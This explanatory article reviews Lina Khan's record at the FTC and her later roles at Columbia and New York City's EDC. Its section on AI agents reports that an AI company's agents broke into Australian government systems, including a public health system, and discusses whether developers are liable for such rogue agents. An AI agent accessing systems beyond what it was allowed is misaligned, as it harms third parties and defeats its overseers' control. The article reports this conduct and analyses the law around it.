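The FTC's wins and losses suggest that its chances depended mostly on the legal theory it used. Meta and Within were not yet direct competitors, so the FTC had to argue that Meta would otherwise have built its own fitness app. The judge accepted that the FTC could win on such a theory but found too little evidence for it. Against Microsoft, the agency argued that the company would keep Activision's games, above all Call of Duty, from rival consoles. Microsoft had offered rivals long contracts to supply the game, and the judge was not persuaded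 that the company would withhold it. Kroger and Albertsons, by contrast, competed for the same shoppers, as did Tapestry's and Capri's handbag brands. Judges have blocked that kind of merger for decades. The FTC also argued that the Kroger deal would hurt unionised workers, but the judge blocked it because of the harm to shoppers.

Khan's supporters reply that a count of courtroom wins misses the mergers she prevented. Their best example is Nvidia's proposed $40 billion purchase of Arm, and the Future of Life Institute's *Federal Trade Commission* credits the agency's complaint with ending it. Arm licensed chip designs to Nvidia's rivals, and Aerojet, which Lockheed tried to buy, supplied engines to Lockheed's rivals. The FTC had rarely sued over deals between a supplier and its customer. Both were real victories, though the FTC shares credit for the Nvidia one with regulators in Britain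 and the European Union, who were also investigating the deal.

Deterrence in the stricter sense means discouraging companies from proposing deals at all, and those deals are much harder to count. Companies notified the government of 3,520 deals in the 2021 fiscal year and only 1,805 in 2023. But sharply rising interest rates also made borrowing for acquisitions more expensive over that period, so the fall is very weak evidence of Khan's influence.

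A better test would compare mergers between competitors with mergers between unrelated companies in the same industry and year. Higher interest rates should discourage both, but a tougher FTC should mostly discourage the first. Researchers could also look at mergers just above and just below the size at which companies must notify the government. If mergers between competitors became unusually common just below that line, companies were probably avoiding the FTC. To find out whether the missing mergers were bad, researchers would also have to estimate how they would have affected prices, perhaps from similar deals that went through. Without such work, the claim that she deterred bad mergers is plausible but unproven, and she may have deterred some good ones too.

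Khan's most durable change to merger policy may be the guidelines that the FTC and the Justice Department issued in December 2023. They explain how the agencies decide which deals to challenge. One of the agencies' main tools is an index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. In a market with firms at 30%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the index is 2,000, and a merger of two of the smallest firms raises it by 200 to 2,200. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies presumed harm only above 2,500 with an increase of more than 200, so they would not have presumed that this merger was harmful. Under the 2023 guidelines, they presume harm above 1,800 with an increase of more than 100, which is close to the threshold used in the 1980s.

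Khan's merger guidelines do not bind judges, and the Tapestry and Kroger deals also exceeded the limits in the old guidelines, so neither case shows that the new limits changed a result. But Andrew Ferguson, the Republican who replaced Khan as chair, told staff in February 2025 to keep using the new guidelines, arguing that the agencies should not rewrite their guidelines with every change of president.

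### Rules, and work on AI

In April 2024 the FTC voted 3 to 2 to ban nearly all noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining or starting a competing business after leaving a job. The agency estimated that these clauses bound about 30 million people. The ban would have let companies keep existing clauses only for senior executives.

Ada Brown, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the FTC's ban on noncompete clauses on 20 August 2024, two weeks before it was to take effect. She ruled that the FTC had no power to make substantive rules about unfair competition, rejecting the reading of the 1914 act that Khan and Chopra had defended in their article. She also found the ban arbitrary because the agency had not justified such a sweeping rule or properly considered narrower ones. A judge in Pennsylvania had taken the opposite view of the FTC's power a month earlier, but no appeals court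 settled the question because the agency dropped its appeals in September 2025. The FTC now challenges noncompete clauses one company at a time.

The "click to cancel" rule of October 2024 would have made companies let customers end a subscription as easily as they started it. A federal appeals court threw out the rule in July 2025, days before companies had to comply with its main terms, because the FTC had not published a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. The law requires one for any rule that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The agency first estimated that the effect would be smaller, and it still didn't publish the analysis after its own hearing officer disagreed. The judges did not say that the FTC lacked the power to make such a rule, so Khan's agency could probably have avoided this loss.

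Her rule on hidden fees survived. It requires sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the full price, including mandatory fees, from the start. The FTC first proposed a rule covering nearly the whole economy, then approved the narrower version 4 to 1 in December 2024. It took effect in May 2025.

In January 2024, Khan's FTC also ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to describe their AI partnerships for a study, without accusing any of them of breaking the law. The staff report of January 2025 found that the big cloud companies had gained rights to revenue and some control over the AI developers, which had agreed to spend much of the money invested in them on their partners' computing services. The staff warned that such terms could make it hard for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.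 In September 2024, the agency announced five cases over deceptive AI claims or uses, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and one against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, after President Trump told it to review orders that might burden AI.

### Trouble inside the agency

Khan's relations with her staff began badly, as the government's annual survey of federal employees shows. In 2020, 87% of FTC respondents agreed that the agency's senior leaders maintained high standards of honesty and integrity. The share fell to 53% in 2021 and 49% in 2022. Employee satisfaction rose again in 2023, reversing more than half of its earlier decline.

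In the summer of 2021 Khan's office badly damaged morale by barring staff from speaking at public events, which many of them resented. It withdrew the ban in 2022 and apologised. Some officials also complained that she had no clear strategy and pushed career staff aside. Khan told Congress in July 2023 that improving morale was a priority. The 2023 figures suggest she made progress, but the first fall is hard to explain without blaming her leadership, since FTC staff had rated their leaders highly under both parties.

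Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner, announced her resignation in February 2023 and accused Khan of disregarding the rule of law and due process. Her main example was Khan's refusal to step aside in the Within case. When Wilson left the following month, no Republican remained on the commission, and none joined until 2024. Their absence made votes easier to win, but it also meant that no Republican voted for or against suing Amazon.

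### Republican admirers and her departure

Khan kept some Republican support throughout. At the July 2023 hearing, Republican Matt Gaetz praised her work and asked her to keep investigating Amazon's Ring doorbell business, while other members of his party attacked her. Ken Buck, another Republican, also defended her. In 2024 J. D. Vance, soon to be vice president, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke well of her, and some people hoped Trump would keep her on.

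Khan's term expired in September 2024, but the law lets a commissioner stay until a successor takes office. Trump made Ferguson chair on 20 January 2025, and Khan left the commission on 31 January. In March Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Bedoya and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter. The Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's removal by 6 to 3 on 29 June 2026, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Only Republicans then remained on the commission. A president can now dismiss any commissioner over a policy disagreement, so a future chair will need the White House's continuing support to bring cases like Khan's.

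## What has she done since leaving the FTC?

Khan went back to Columbia Law School, where she is an associate professor and teaches antitrust and the law of infrastructure industries. From November 2025 she also helped lead Zohran Mamdani's transition to the mayor's office in New York City, and she now chairs the board of the city's Economic Development Corporation (EDC). None of these jobs lets her sue a company or block a merger, so she has to rely mostly on persuasion.

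### The Center at Columbia

On 2 April 2026 Columbia launched the Center for Law and the Economy, which Khan directs with Lev Menand, a banking law scholar who has worked at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It studies the laws that shape markets, including antitrust, consumer protection, banking and administrative law. Columbia Law School said that the Center's fellows will do research that governments can use, and that the Center will train future law professors and officials. Students anywhere in the United States can join its network, which offers events, research projects and annual awards.

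At least seven people in the Center for Law and the Economy's *Staff Directory* worked at the FTC during Khan's term, including Sarah Miller, her chief of staff; Stephanie Nguyen, who founded the agency's Office of Technology; and Shaoul Sussman, who helped run its competition lawsuits. Doha Mekki, who was briefly acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also joined, as did Seth Frotman, formerly the top lawyer at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

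Nguyen is working on how companies use surveillance and AI to set prices, a subject Khan reported on in 2014. Mekki is studying algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software may help competitors keep prices high. Sussman is writing an antitrust casebook with Khan, Zephyr Teachout and Tim Wu, a Columbia professor who advised President Biden on competition policy. The casebook could matter a good deal, because the four choose which court rulings students read and which to treat as mistakes.

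The Center for Law and the Economy has promised papers and reports. It lists a New York Times article that Khan and Mekki published on 20 April.

Because it has so many of Khan's former staff, the Center will probably be better at developing her ideas than at testing them. It would be well placed to study whether her FTC deterred harmful mergers, for example, but its announced projects are mostly about law, history and technology. Its announced funders are all foundations or similar organisations, so it should be less exposed to pressure from a technology company than Barry Lynn's group was at New America. But one of them is the Omidyar Network, whose co-founder Pierre Omidyar also founded eBay, which competes with Amazon.

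### Looking for unused powers

Mamdani, a democratic socialist, won the mayoral election in November 2025 after campaigning on the cost of living. The next day he named Khan one of four co-chairs of his transition team. Her spokesman said she would advise on economic policy and personnel, according to Bloomberg's *NYC's Mamdani Names Ex-FTC Chief Lina Khan to Transition Team* (2025).

A New York mayor needs the state's approval for many things, including raising income taxes. Khan therefore looked for old laws that would let Mamdani act alone, as PYMNTS reported in *Lina Khan Reviews NYC Executive Authority Ahead of Mamdani Administration* (2025). Semafor reported the same month that Mamdani wanted her help using the city's consumer protection power.

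That power comes mainly from a 1969 city law against deceptive and "unconscionable" trade practices. A practice can be unconscionable if there is a gross disparity between what consumers pay and what they get, which could cover some very high prices. But the city can punish an unconscionable practice only if a local law or agency rule already describes it.

Khan and Rohit Chopra had wanted the FTC to make rules in much the same way, but the city has stronger legal authority to do so because its law expressly lets the consumer protection commissioner define forbidden practices by rule.

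On 5 January 2026, in his first week in office, Mamdani signed an executive order telling the city's consumer protection agency to act against companies that make subscriptions hard to cancel. Samuel Levine, the agency's commissioner, had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau under Khan while it wrote the federal "click to cancel" rule. The city's subscription-cancellation rules followed in July 2026. City agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. The FTC's version failed because of a federal requirement for an economic analysis, which does not apply to the city.

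It is unclear how much of this was Khan's doing. At a press conference, Mamdani credited her with helping to find appointees and identify reforms that would quickly help consumers and workers, but he did not name the reforms (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2026). Miller (2026), in *NY Dirt*, reports that she pursued hidden "junk fees" as his adviser. Neither account shows that she proposed the subscription rules, and Levine had worked on the federal version himself, so he had little need for her to suggest them.

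### Chairing the EDC

On 22 July 2026 Mamdani announced that Khan would chair the EDC's board and that Anthony Shorris would be its president. Shorris was a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey and had been first deputy mayor under Bill de Blasio. The EDC manages city property, including the Hunts Point food distribution centre, runs the ferry system and helps finance development.

Khan's first day at the EDC was 30 September, according to *Lina Khan starts at the EDC today* (Tissera and Donaldson, 2026). Some accounts date her term from the July announcement, but the September date is better. Shorris did not start until September either, according to *Mamdani's EDC head warns of 'unbridled growth' in first big speech* (Donaldson, 2026). The EDC's executive committee was due to consider a loan for a grocery site on 4 August, before Khan started, so she should not get the credit or the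 blame for that vote.

The president runs the EDC day to day, while the board guides its strategy and must approve its projects and deals (Kim, 2026, *Mamdani to appoint antitrust crusader Lina Khan as chair*). Past projects include Hudson Yards, the High Line and Cornell's technology campus on Roosevelt Island. Khan has one vote on a board of 27, so *Mamdani Names Government Vet Anthony Shorris to Lead EDC* (Commercial Observer, 2026) overstates her power when it reports that she would approve all the EDC's projects.

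Much of the work goes through a smaller executive committee. NYCEDC's *Notice of Regular Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) includes the minutes of a June meeting, held before Khan arrived. The committee unanimously approved a staff plan to rebuild the Coney Island boardwalk after questions from the chair and another member. It also considered a grant of up to $17.8 million for new laboratories at Vanderbilt University's New York campus, money for summer concerts and a contract to repair refrigeration systems. The committee can meet without the chair. The September 2025 attendance list in NYCEDC's *Minutes of the Regular Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) includes the president at the time but not the chair.

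Khan's influence will probably depend more on her closeness to Mamdani, who appoints most of the board, than on her vote. She can also ask harder questions about what the city gets in return for its land and money. Kim notes that critics have long thought the EDC too friendly to business, and many of Khan's supporters presumably hope she will change that. But she will need to persuade other directors. They include a union president, several people from real estate, and William Floyd, who handles state and local government relations for JPMorganChase and used to do similar work for Google.

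Business groups welcomed Shorris but were wary of Khan. Steven Fulop, who heads the Partnership for New York City, said her appointment sent "a mixed message" because she had built her reputation on fighting large companies, while the EDC exists to attract investment. The worry is reasonable, since a company deciding whether to open an office in New York may not want to discuss its plans with someone who once tried to block its merger. But Shorris and his staff will handle most of those discussions, and the EDC has no power to enforce antitrust law. Khan said at the press conference that the city's business community includes independent pharmacists and bodegas as well as Fortune 500 companies, and she wanted all of them to have access to the agency.

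Ronna McDaniel, chair of the Competitiveness Coalition, a conservative free-market group, was much harsher. In NOTUS's *Mamdani Taps Lina Khan for Key Role in His Administration*, she calls the appointment "a disaster in the making" and blames Khan for mismanagement and job losses at the federal level. The surveys of FTC staff lend some support to the charge of mismanagement, but the charge about job losses would be much harder to prove, partly because mergers often eliminate jobs too. Semafor's reporter took nearly the opposite view, offering another version of the unproven deterrence claim: that some of today's most valuable companies might have sold themselves to bigger ones if Khan and her colleagues had not made such deals risky.

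The EDC's most closely watched project is a set of five city-run grocery stores, one in each borough. Shorris said in July that the stores were a top priority and that he thought the city had found two of the sites. They are awkward for Khan, who made her name by warning about a retailer that could afford to lose money. If a city store pays no rent, it might sell a carton of milk for $4 when the bodega next door needs $4.50 to cover its costs. The city would have no obvious reason to raise the price after the bodega closed, so this would not be predation in the sense of her Amazon article, but the bodega's owner would still be out of business. Five stores can't do much harm in a city of more than eight million people, but a larger program could, and the board would be a good place to ask how the stores will set their prices.

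Khan had been chair for only about two months by early December, too short a time to judge her by the EDC's projects.

### AI agents and existing law

Khan's most prominent public argument since leaving office has been about AI companies. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of several of them signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves. President Trump called it a "constitution" and described it as "morally" binding. That Friday, OpenAI disclosed that it had hacked a second Australian government agency. A week earlier, it had revealed the first such hack, in which one of its AI agents broke into a public health system.

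Khan appeared on ABC two days later and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26*, 2026). She compared the new agreement to the promises social media companies had made a decade earlier, and accused Meta of concealing evidence that its products harmed children.

She had also written that week that existing laws could make a difference if officials enforced them. On air she listed product liability, consumer protection, tort law, public nuisance and laws against cybersecurity breaches. She thought it "totally laughable" that a new technology should get a blanket exemption from them.

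The interviewer, George Stephanopoulos, asked whether AI developers could be liable for agents that go rogue, given that they do not intend this. Khan said some private lawsuits were already raising the question. In her view, the companies' position gets worse if they keep developing agents in the same way, without full safeguards, after a pattern of dangerous behaviour has emerged. She noted that the FTC had brought cases against companies with inadequate cybersecurity while she was chair.

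Her answer is strongest on tort law, which often does not require intent. A negligence plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a company whose agents have already broken into other people's systems would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen another break-in. Product liability can also cover unintended harm, although courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

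The objection is stronger when applied to the computer crime laws. The main federal statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, so a prosecutor might have to show that someone at the company meant the agent to do it. Khan's comparison with the FTC's cybersecurity cases is also imperfect. Those cases mainly involved companies that failed to protect their own customers' data, whereas an agent that breaks into a stranger's server harms someone who may never have used the product.

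Khan wanted investigations into what the AI companies knew about their agents, and she called on Congress to legislate, as it had for railways, medicines and nuclear power, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The two demands are complementary, because liability mostly applies after someone has been hurt and new legislation could require precautions first.

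She was less convincing about her old agency. The FTC had just confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies, and Khan guessed it might be a way to keep political leverage over them. She had some reason to be suspicious, since the president can now fire commissioners at will. But she also said the administration had given "a total green light to corporate lawbreakers", even though the FTC and 22 states had sued Amazon over its advertising auctions only five weeks earlier.

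### Her standing in both parties

Democrats were divided over Khan before she left office. In 2024 two prominent donors, Reid Hoffman and Barry Diller, said they wanted Kamala Harris to replace Khan if Harris won the presidency, while leading progressives defended Khan. Mamdani has since given her two important roles, and Julie Su, his deputy mayor for economic justice, praised her for making powerful institutions answer to the public. This is good evidence that the party's left supports her, but Mamdani and Su are not typical Democrats, so their praise is weak evidence of whether the next Democratic president would want her back in Washington.

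Some Republicans at the FTC still criticize how she ran it. In September 2026 Mark Meador, a Republican commissioner, accused her of putting personal and political priorities ahead of the agency's work on competition, as Keith (2026) reports in *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*. Christine Wilson made a similar complaint when she resigned in 2023. Yet the commission's Republicans have continued some of Khan's most important work, including the monopoly case against Amazon, so they seem to object more to her leadership than to her policies as a whole.
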